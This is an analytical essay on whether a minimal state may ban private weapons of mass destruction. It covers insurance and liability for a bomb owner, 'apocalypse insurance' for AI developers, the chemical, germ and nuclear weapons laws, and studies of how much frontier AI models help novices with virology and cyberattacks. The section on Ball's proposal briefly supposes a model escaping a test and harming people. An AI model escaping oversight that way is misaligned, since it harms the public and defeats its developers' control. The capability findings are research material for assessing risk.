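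The insurer would also want to know what weapons the client keeps. A handgun might raise the premium slightly, or even lower it if the insurer thinks armed households deter crime. Murphy thinks probably no insurer would offer a policy to someone with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In his later reply to Newhard, he says an insurer might accept a nuclear power plant built to impeccable standards and staffed by experts, but would balk at a sarin shop that twenty "former" Navy SEALs want to open downtown.

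This approach has an advantage over the pinpointing test, which depends only on whether someone could use a weapon harmlessly. An insurer considers what the owner is likely to do with the weapon and how well he guards it, and can charge him less if he reduces the danger. In one of Murphy's examples, a $10 million bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a $15 million bridge has a 1 per cent chance. Insuring the cheaper bridge costs about $1 million a year and insuring the better one about $150,000, so the savings on insurance cover the better bridge's extra cost in about six years. A laboratory that stores dangerous microbes would have a similar financial reason to buy better seals.

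Murphy's policies compensate a client's victims, whereas in Hoppe's *The Private Production of Defense* people mainly insure themselves against attack. Hoppe's insurers turn away known aggressors, forbid their clients to provoke anyone, and give discounts to clients who own weapons. Hoppe regards atomic bombs as a product of wars between states, because private firms that killed bystanders would have to answer to the bystanders' insurers. That may explain why a protection firm would not want an atomic bomb, but he does not discuss a peaceful individual who already has one.

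Premiums in Hoppe's system also vary by neighbourhood, so Bobby's neighbours would pay more for living near his bomb, and he might pay no more than they do. Their insurers would have a motive to buy him out, but Hoppe wants insurers to expel known criminals, and Bobby is not one. Under Murphy's kind of policy, the bill would at least go to the owner.

### The uninsured owner

Murphy relies on exclusion to make people buy insurance. Someone without it would struggle to get a full-time job or a loan, and many businesses and residential areas would not let him in. Since every road would have a private owner, he might have trouble even leaving home.

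Fegley and Dominiak imagine communities with agreed weapons rules. These communities could rely on covenants, which are agreements that bind whoever owns a piece of land. Neighbours could enforce a covenant against atomic bombs without proving that possession is aggression, but only if Bobby had accepted it when he bought his house.

Exclusion works best on people who want to keep dealing with others. It would quickly persuade a shopkeeper, but a rich, well-stocked recluse could hold out for years, and it would not deter someone who planned to die in the explosion. Murphy replies that uninsured people will commit some crimes under any legal system, and that private detectives would hunt them down afterwards. This is a reasonable answer for burglary, but detectives who act after an atomic bomb has gone off would be too late to prevent the deaths it causes.

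The neighbours could close the gap by requiring anyone who keeps such a weapon to insure it, and by seizing it if he doesn't. If no insurer would cover an atomic bomb, this rule would amount to a ban, and insurers instead of legislators would decide which weapons are forbidden. The neighbours would also need a right to take the property of someone who has not yet harmed anyone, and Fegley and Dominiak deny that the neighbours have this right.

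### Damage that nobody can pay for

Nozick thought that people who deal voluntarily with a corporation could agree to limit what it owes them. Its liability to outsiders would be unlimited, and he presumed that it would buy insurance to cover this. But even with unlimited liability, a corporation and its insurer can pay only as much as they have.

Suppose Bobby has $1 million, and each year his bomb has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding and doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. Bobby can lose only his $1 million, so his liability costs him an average of $1,000 a year. A safety device that halved the risk would spare other people an average of $500 million a year, but it would save Bobby only $500. Liability alone gives him no reason to spend more than $500 a year on the device.

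An insurer has the same problem on a larger scale. A firm with $10 billion can lose no more than $10 billion, so it could break even by charging Bobby $10 million a year, a hundredth of the average damage. It could undercut a more careful rival, and nobody would discover until the bomb went off that it couldn't pay. Murphy expects customers to leave insurers that refuse legitimate claims, but an insurer can pay small claims for decades and still be unable to pay for the destruction of a city. Hoppe points out that insurers share their risks with international reinsurers, whose combined wealth he thinks exceeds that of most governments. That would help after one explosion, provided the reinsurers had not made the same promise to too many other people.

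If a disaster kills everyone, even a rich and honest insurer pays nothing. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, remarks that if AI wipes out humanity, no humans will be left to sue. An insurer could profitably sell cover against the end of the world for a few dollars because nobody would ever make a claim, so the worst risk would have one of the lowest premiums.

### Paying everyone in advance

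Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, proposes to solve this by requiring payment before any harm occurs. His *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI* (2023) starts with a factory whose lead dust endangers the child next door. A libertarian can make the owner pay for the damage without giving up free markets. If the damage might exceed what the owner can pay, he should have to carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits when things go well and leaves other people with the losses when they don't, which Soares calls "an indirect form of probabilistic theft".

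He argues that AI developers are taking such a risk with everyone's lives and, since they could not pay afterwards, must either pay each person now for permission to take it or stop. This scheme is closer to Nozick's option of paying everyone exposed to a risk. As a reader of the post objected, it is not really insurance, because it pays out in advance.

Suppose a developer must compensate each of 8 billion people for a small risk of death, at a rate of $1 million per life, a tenth of the figure that American agencies use. A one-in-a-million risk would cost the developer $1 per person, or $8 billion in total. A one-in-a-thousand risk would cost $1,000 per person, or $8 trillion, which is several per cent of the world's annual output.

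Real prices would probably rise faster than the risk, because money is no use to the dead and there is a limit to how much it can improve a life. A simple model shows the effect. Give death a value of 0 and a person's present life a value of 1, and suppose that no amount of money could raise that value above 1.25. Let a payment of x dollars raise it to 1 + 0.25 × x / (x + 250,000). The lowest payment the person would accept for a chance p of dying is then the x that solves

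(1 − p) × (1 + 0.25 × x / (x + 250,000)) = 1

| Chance of death | Price at a flat $1 million per life | Price in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,005 |
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 19 in 100 | $190,000 | $3.8 million |
| 1 in 5 | $200,000 | no sum is enough |

The numbers are invented, but any such limit means there is a risk that no amount of money can compensate for. Another reader said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. Extinction also removes a common reason for taking dangerous work, which is to leave money to one's family. At a 1 in 10 risk, the developer would owe $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times the world's annual output, so there would not be enough goods for people to buy with their payments.

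One refusal could block a developer, as it could block Bobby, but the developer needs consent from the whole world rather than from one city. Even if only one person in a billion would refuse whatever the price, we would expect about eight refusals, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. An arbitrator could remove the veto by setting a standard price. But the people who refused would then face the risk against their will, and Soares could no longer call the payment a trade.

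The arbitrator would also have to estimate the risk. One commenter took a forecast that AI has a 0.38 per cent chance of causing an apocalypse before 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its output, and spread the expected loss over 77 years. The result was about $100 billion a year for all developers together. At a 10 per cent risk, the same method gives about $2.6 trillion a year. A commenter sympathetic to hardline libertarianism feared that officials with this much discretion could punish many activities that ought to thrive in a free society. The fear is reasonable, since there is no record of past losses from which to calculate a premium for an apocalypse.

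Soares would let developers pay partly with a share of the wealth their technology creates, but this may make payment too easy. A company that had planned to keep 10 per cent of the future's wealth could promise to keep only 9 per cent. As a commenter pointed out, it would then have changed a hypothetical ledger while still endangering everyone as before. However, if developers may not count the benefits at all, the premium could block a project with a small chance of disaster and a large chance of curing most diseases. People who expected those cures might accept a lower payment, but they could not consent for anyone else.

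Soares replied that he was defending two claims, not offering a finished policy. The first is that people who risk others' lives and property without being able to pay for the damage are doing something like stealing. The second is that they must pay in advance if the victims would all die. The objections about price and estimation make the scheme impractical, but they don't refute either claim.

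### Charging for the disaster before it happens

A court cannot collect damages for extinction, but it could award punitive damages, which are sums beyond what the victim lost, for smaller accidents that have the same cause. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed this for AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024).

Suppose a flaw in an AI system creates a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, which costs $8 billion at the flat price. If the flaw has an even chance of causing a survivable accident first, a court could add $16 billion to the damages for that accident, and the developer would pay $8 billion on average. But if the chance of a survivable accident is only 1 in 1,000, the court would have to add $8 trillion, which no company could pay. Punitive damages therefore work best for dangers that usually cause a survivable accident first, unlike Bobby's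 bomb, which might go years without an accident and then destroy the city.

Trout (2024) would have the government collect the money earlier. Developers who train models above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk, and the government would cover the damage from a disaster. The fee would give developers a reason to be careful even if no accident ever happens. But the programme is compulsory, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

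AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Investors put up money in advance, earn interest while nothing goes wrong, and lose the money if the disaster happens. Developers with worse safety practices would pay a higher rate. Because investors have already put up the money, the bonds avoid the risk of an insurer promising more than it can pay. But the bonds pay only up to a fixed amount, and investors have no financial reason to charge extra for a disaster that would kill them along with everyone else.

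### What insurers are doing about AI

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) reports that Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance forms, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in 2026. Insurers can add it to the general liability policies that businesses buy to cover injuries and property damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to use such forms. State regulators have approved over 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026). Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* explains that some exclusions cover the development of AI as well as its use.

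Murphy predicted that a refusal to insure would keep dangerous weapons out of people's homes. Insurers' refusals to cover AI have not stopped AI companies from building models, because few of the people those companies deal with insist on insurance. Murphy could fairly answer that the current market is not the system he proposed, since governments run the courts and approve insurance policies. The AI exclusions are also weak evidence about extreme risks, because they mostly concern everyday claims, and Jones Day notes that other kinds of policy may still cover some AI losses.

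They do show that insurers may decline a risk without trying to price it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers can make firms safer by offering lower premiums to those that adopt good practices. An insurer provides no such incentive if it excludes companies regardless of how careful they are.

### Ball's bargain

Soares wants developers to pay for all the risk they create. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes excusing them from some of their liability if they agree to private oversight. A government commission would license competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that were certified could not be sued when a customer misused their models to harm someone, unless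 the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. If a fraudster robs thousands of people by telephone, they cannot sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything anyone ever does with it. In his view, lawsuits over misuse would leave untrained judges and juries to write the first AI safety standards, and would encourage victims to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault.

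Many libertarians would agree that a seller is not responsible for a customer's crime. Nozick's first version of the further-decision principle similarly protects an engineer who publishes plans of bank alarms. But the comparison with the telephone is weaker for a product that could help a customer kill thousands of people. Ball himself allows that the protection might end above a certain number of deaths, or above $500 million in property damage. Without such a limit, victims of a huge attack could sue only the attacker, who would almost certainly be unable to pay.

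To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence. All its clients would then lose their protection, which gives them a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But a certifier would not have to compensate anyone when a model it certified does harm, whereas Murphy's insurers inspect aircraft because they pay for the crashes. A certifier would risk only its business, which may be worth far less than the damage.

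The Dispatch points out that developers have little reason to join the bargain unless liability remains unpleasant. The bargain could fail to attract a reckless start-up with little to lose in court, just as Murphy's boycott could fail to influence a recluse. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports Ball's general vision as long as market incentives shape AI development, but doubts that it suits secret development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, insists that government must keep the authority to act when private assurers fail.

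Ball and Soares disagree less than their proposals suggest, because they mostly worry about different dangers. Ball would leave a developer fully liable if its model escaped from a test and began harming people, a scenario closer to the one Soares fears. But that liability would be worth nothing if the escaped model killed everyone. Ball's scheme would reduce this danger only if the certifiers' standards reduced it.

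### Why Soares turns to the state

Despite his libertarian argument, Soares wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development until people understand the technology or can handle it better. He would prefer a world in which developers had to pay or stop, and anyone who did neither lost the right to trade with civilised people, but he doubts that humanity can organise this. He turns to governments as a last resort because they already exist and have had some success in cooperating over nuclear weapons, though he has little confidence that they will succeed.

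This is consistent with his argument if no developer can afford the premium, because a company that cannot pay would have to stop under either system. But if a developer can show that its risk is very small, apocalypse insurance would let it buy permission to proceed, while a general shutdown would still forbid its work. Soares accepts this drawback because he thinks the present risk is enormous. A libertarian who puts the risk at one in a million could therefore accept his whole argument about theft and still oppose the shutdown.

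## How can a ban on weapons avoid banning ordinary materials and tools?

Anyone who enforces a ban on private weapons, whether a state, a protection firm or a neighbour, must know what counts as a weapon. The pinpointing test can't settle this alone, because many ordinary things can do harm that nobody can confine to wrongdoers. Block and Block raise this difficulty against their own rule. An exploding nuclear power station would kill bystanders, and airliners sometimes crash on people who never agreed to bear the risk. A deadly virus could escape from a laboratory, and a home run can break a window outside a roofless baseball stadium.

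They answer that the ban does not cover power stations, aircraft and laboratories, because these are not weapons. Their test is whether a reasonable person would see the object as a weapon. They think no reasonable person would see an airliner that way, though they make an exception for the planes that Japanese kamikaze pilots flew in the Second World War. But they think anyone would call a live nuclear bomb in a city a weapon, even if its owner said it was art.

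The word "weapon" can refer either to what a thing is for or to what someone does with it. The Blocks need the first meaning, because their art collector never means to use his bomb. A year after the Blocks published, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. This does not refute the Blocks, since the planes were weapons only in the second sense, and hardly anyone concluded that airlines should give up their fleets.

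Calling something a weapon also doesn't tell us how dangerous it is. People who live beside a badly run virus laboratory may be at greater risk than people who live beside a stable bomb in a vault. The Blocks could reply that a bomb kills people when it works as designed, while a power station kills them only when it fails. That is a good reason to expect more deaths from bombs, and Kinsella's clause on devices of mass destruction similarly refers to their normal operation. But this reason concerns only probability, so it cannot show that a laboratory may impose any level of risk because it isn't a weapon.

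### A trigger one mile away

Block and Block imagine a nuclear bomb that is complete except that its trigger is a mile away. They ask whether the law should forbid this, then repeat the question with the trigger at 100 yards, ten feet, one inch and one millimetre. If the parts are very close together, a sneeze might set the bomb off. A mile is safer, but a determined attacker could easily drive that far. If the law forbids separate parts because someone could assemble them, it seems to forbid stockpiling copper, zinc and uranium too, which the Blocks consider absurd.

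They conclude that the problem has no real solution, because distance is a continuum. They compare it to asking how close a fist must come to someone's nose before he may defend himself. They think the best available answer is to rely on context and the opinion of a reasonable man, though they admit this is less satisfying than a definite rule.

A vague boundary doesn't defeat the rule, since every speed limit also draws a somewhat arbitrary line. The weakness is that distance is the wrong measure. A trigger in another of Bobby's garages across town would hardly delay him, but one a metre away in a safe that only his neighbours can open would stop him. The parts also differ in importance, so a law can control bomb-grade uranium and leave copper and zinc alone.

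### Purpose, type and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty in force since 1997, deals with the problem of separate parts directly. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, three kinds of thing are chemical weapons "together or separately":

- toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to make them), unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose;
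- munitions and devices specifically designed to do harm by releasing those toxic chemicals;
- equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions.

Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A pool owner with a tub of chlorine tablets therefore has no chemical weapon. If he fills a warehouse with chlorine gas and says it is for the pool, the quantity is inconsistent with his claim.

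The definition also covers binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart until they mix to form a poison. Either chemical is banned if its owner intends it for the weapon, even if he stores the two in different buildings. A paint factory may still keep the same chemical as a raw material. The definition thus uses purpose to decide what is banned, whereas the Blocks wanted to use distance.

The treaty classifies munitions by their design instead. A shell built to spread nerve gas is a chemical weapon even when it is empty. The Blocks would let their collector keep the empty casing of a hydrogen bomb, but under this definition a collector could not keep empty gas shells. The stricter rule makes it harder to prepare an attack in stages, but it also forbids some harmless objects.

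The treaty also sets numerical limits. A plant that makes one of the most tightly controlled chemicals as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant accepts declaration and inspection. The exact figure is arbitrary, but a manager can measure in advance whether her plant is within the limit, whereas she could not be sure how a reasonable man would judge it.

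American law follows the treaty closely. The U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly own, possess or use any chemical weapon, and it defines these weapons by the treaty's test of purpose, type and quantity. It exempts pepper spray and other personal self-defence devices. It also makes the owner of a seized weapon pay the full cost of its seizure and destruction, whereas Mack would have neighbours pay at least part of the cost of removing a dangerous tree.

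### Germs, from the soil to the vault

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who possesses a germ or toxin for use as a weapon may go to prison for life. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers possessing a type or quantity that a peaceful purpose such as research does not reasonably justify. Congress added this offence in October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks. Prosecutors can use it without proving that the owner planned to hurt anyone, so a man who grew anthrax out of idle curiosity might go to prison.

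To a libertarian, the older offence, which requires a bad purpose, differs greatly from the newer one, which requires the lack of a good justification. Rothbard placed the whole burden of proof on the accuser, and Watner thought a person may own a thing without having any use for it. Both would have reason to object to the newer offence, although it is a much greater obstacle to an attacker who keeps his plans to himself.

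Owners of the most dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax, must have a good purpose and also register. An unregistered owner faces up to five years in prison. Congress bars some people from possessing these agents at all, including convicted felons, unlawful drug users, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people under indictment for a serious crime. The law exempts germs in their natural environment, so a farmer doesn't break it by owning a field with anthrax in the soil.

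The rule for smallpox is simpler. Nobody may knowingly possess the virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. Wanting to develop a cure is not a defence for a private scientist. The ban also covers derivatives of the main smallpox strain that keep more than 85 per cent of its genetic sequence, so nobody can avoid it by making a few changes.

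### A thumb burn as a chemical attack

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014) shows what can happen when a law defines weapons mainly by purpose. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs, from Amazon. At least 24 times, she went to Haynes's home and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and Haynes avoided them every time but once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

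Local police did nothing, but postal inspectors put up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

All nine justices voted to reverse the judgment against her, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover her crime. She seemed to fit its definition, since both chemicals could kill in high enough doses and she had no peaceful purpose. But Roberts observed that on this reading, a parent who considers poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar already possesses a chemical weapon. He relied instead on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon", which depends on both the chemicals and the circumstances. The same chemicals might be weapons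 if someone put them in a city's water supply.

Justice Scalia, joined on this point by Thomas and Alito, replied that Congress had written its own definition and that Bond plainly fell within it. He still voted for her because he thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish such a local crime. He also complained that the majority had made the law unintelligible, asking how something that is only stockpiled or possessed could count as a chemical weapon if that depends on the circumstances of its use.

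Roberts reached the more sensible result, but Scalia's question is a serious problem for anyone who, like the Blocks, relies on a reasonable person's judgement. People need to know whether they are committing a crime before a court examines the circumstances. Congress could have reduced this problem by limiting the crime to people who meant to kill many others. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that most of the few earlier prosecutions involved terrorist plots or substances that could seriously harm many people, including one defendant who had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450.

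The justices were deciding how power is divided between the federal government and the states, not whether Bond had a right to poison Haynes. Pennsylvania could have prosecuted her for assault or reckless endangerment. A minimal state could do the same without deciding whether the poison was a weapon, because Bond put it on Haynes's property and tried to injure her.

### Private fuel, forbidden bombs

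Nuclear law relies less on the owner's intentions. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to possess an atomic weapon, with exceptions for government programmes, and sets the penalty at 25 years to life. Congress also had to distinguish bombs from reactors, since both use atomic energy. Under the Code, a device is an atomic weapon if its "principal purpose" is use as a weapon or the development of one. Reactors belong to a separate class that excludes atomic weapons, and their owners need a licence. This resembles the Blocks' distinction between weapons and power stations, except that Congress regulates the power stations too.

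A court would probably judge the principal purpose of Bobby's bomb by what it is built to do, even if he argued that he kept it as a decoration. A bomb designed only to blow up meteors would be a harder case. But even if a court accepted either argument, the owner would still need a licence for the plutonium or enriched uranium inside.

At first, American law required the federal government to own all special nuclear material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, so private companies leased the fuel for their reactors. President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, announced the end of this rule, which he considered no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. He added that the government would keep the necessary control, and U.S. Congress (1964) preserved the existing power to regulate the material for defence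 and public safety. From 1973, companies had to own their reactor fuel rather than lease it.

The change separated ownership from freedom of use. Watner argues that honest acquisition gives a person full ownership of the bomb. But a power company can buy uranium honestly, own it, profit from it and sell it to another licence holder without having any right to turn it into a bomb. The government did not need to own the fuel to prevent that. Rothbard would still call the licence an invasion of property, but a smaller one than a state monopoly on the material.

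### What could a minimal state accept?

These laws use four techniques: they forbid the weapon itself, forbid having materials for a weapons purpose, require a licence for the materials, or punish the weapon's use. Each technique restricts different people, so a libertarian may accept one and reject another.

Punishing the use is the least controversial approach. It places no burden on innocent owners, and it suits a case like Bond's, where the victim is alive and a court can order the attacker to pay her. But it is almost useless against someone willing to die in an atomic explosion.

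Banning possession for a harmful purpose lets the state act earlier and still leaves most owners alone. This fits the weaker form of Nozick's further-decision principle, though Rothbard would probably require an overt attack or an immediate threat first. The main burden falls on innocent people whose purposes look suspicious, and it is heavier if owners have to justify themselves, as under the 2001 offence. The ban also fails to catch owners who are merely careless and those who lie convincingly about their purpose.

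Licensing the input catches some of these people, because an inspector can check the locks without knowing what the owner intends. Nozick's theory best supports licensing where harm could occur without any further wrong decision, as when stored germs leak. But every honest laboratory must then face paperwork, delays and the risk that an official unfairly refuses permission. Excluding people because of an indictment or a history of mental illness is harder to defend, since it restrains them for what they might do. Nozick would require compensation for a microbiologist who lost her only livelihood this way.

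Banning an object is the simplest technique to enforce, and its cost depends on how many people have an innocent use for the object. Suppose a million households keep a cleaning fluid that can also kill, and ten of them intend to poison someone. A ban would restrict 999,990 innocent households. If the public owed each of them $50 for the disadvantage, it would pay about $50 million. Now suppose ten people want an atomic bomb, and nine of them mean to use it. A ban would restrict one innocent person, who only wants the bomb for his collection, and the public would owe him nothing.

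A ban on atomic bombs would affect few innocent owners, but for a believer in side constraints that does not make it just. Nozick's further-decision principle would still protect even a single collector if his bomb were stable. His theory gives more support to a ban on private stocks of smallpox. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory, though nobody had decided to harm her. A private owner might promise better seals, but if they failed, the disease could spread far beyond the people who had trusted his promise.

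## What can frontier AI models add to the power to do mass harm?

A ban on private smallpox restricts hardly anyone with an innocent purpose, but almost everyone has innocent uses for frontier models, so the case for restricting them depends heavily on how much danger they add. Researchers call this "uplift", which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than with the tools they already had, such as search engines and textbooks. A model that repeats what is in a library book provides little uplift, even if the information is alarming. The best way to measure uplift is to compare people who have AI with similar people who don't, but few published tests do this.

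### Answering questions about viruses

Models overtook human experts on written biology questions before anyone knew whether this would help an amateur. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. That result doesn't show what an amateur could do with the model's help.

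*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which novices answered hard biology questions with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on a test of practical virology, and from 0.104 to 0.413 on a test about human pathogens. Novices with AI often came close to or exceeded the experts' scores.

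The researchers estimated an overall odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds of 5 to 95 are about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a success rate of 0.219 / 1.219, or 18 per cent. So the novices with AI were right between three and four times as often as those without it, but they were still wrong more than four times out of five, and one wrong answer can ruin a long experiment.

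Written tests also leave out much of the difficulty of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI explains that older tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas real laboratories produce failed experiments and ambiguous images.

### Doing the work in a laboratory

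The largest public trial of AI's effect on laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

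The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and the judges did not know which group had produced the results. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent).

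This result is reassuring but imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, or it might have more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They estimate that, because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

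The AI group did better on the less strict measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

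Participants both with and without AI rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed with it.

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks himself, probably in secret. But he could spend years on it and use a newer model.

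The models' age may matter a great deal. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task began with a planning stage that required only a computer. They found that only 29 people in the AI group had gone into the laboratory with a workable plan for this task, of whom 12, or 41 per cent, succeeded at the bench. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting through the planning stage, which put the success rate at 21 per cent and made it look as though most of them had failed for lack of practical skill.

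The models had often given bad advice, including some consequential mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received good ones and then done as well as the other 29, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spot a bad plan may also be more careful in the lab. But it undermines the idea that beginners' poor lab skills will protect everyone however good the models become.

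Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and can't easily get from a text. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so a lack of experience is a poor form of security. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, because more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to finish a harmless exercise. But the participants were beginners with eight weeks and no teacher, and a determined person could take a course.

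Machines may also take over some of the manual lab work. Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner notes that the experiments didn't involve cells or animals and don't show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

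### What experts gain, and where developers draw the line

A trained biologist is a more plausible attacker than an undergraduate with no laboratory experience, but the evidence about experts comes mostly from written plans. Anthropic has found that biologists with PhDs write better virology plans with a model than with the internet alone, though even the best plans had flaws. To test its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave expert teams two demanding research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model.

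Those figures suggest that the model saved a lot of time, but they are opinions about what would have happened without it. The graders have also never given a plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgment later that month in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude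 Opus 5.5, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

OpenAI's ratings are similar. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical". Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. A model could meet that standard without adding much to what other AI models already offer.

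The developers' judgement that their models could help a novice is compatible with the 2025 trial, which tested models more than a year older. But the judgement is weaker evidence than the trial, because no comparable trial has shown that the new models do help. Developers also choose their own thresholds. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what score would have met the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its definition of the novel-weapons threshold a few months earlier.

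Outside testers provide a partial check. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but not distinctly more capable than its predecessors.

Anthropic announced in September that it had blocked scientists using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were involved. Work that could support a weapon may also support a vaccine, so these cases don't prove what the scientists intended. But they are a reason to worry about trained scientists and state-backed groups as well as lone amateurs.

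### Flaws in software and in mathematics

An attack on a computer needs no laboratory, so a model can do much more of the work itself. Attackers look for a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for cybersecurity, which none of its models had received before. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits. Both GPT-6.2 models now have the same rating.

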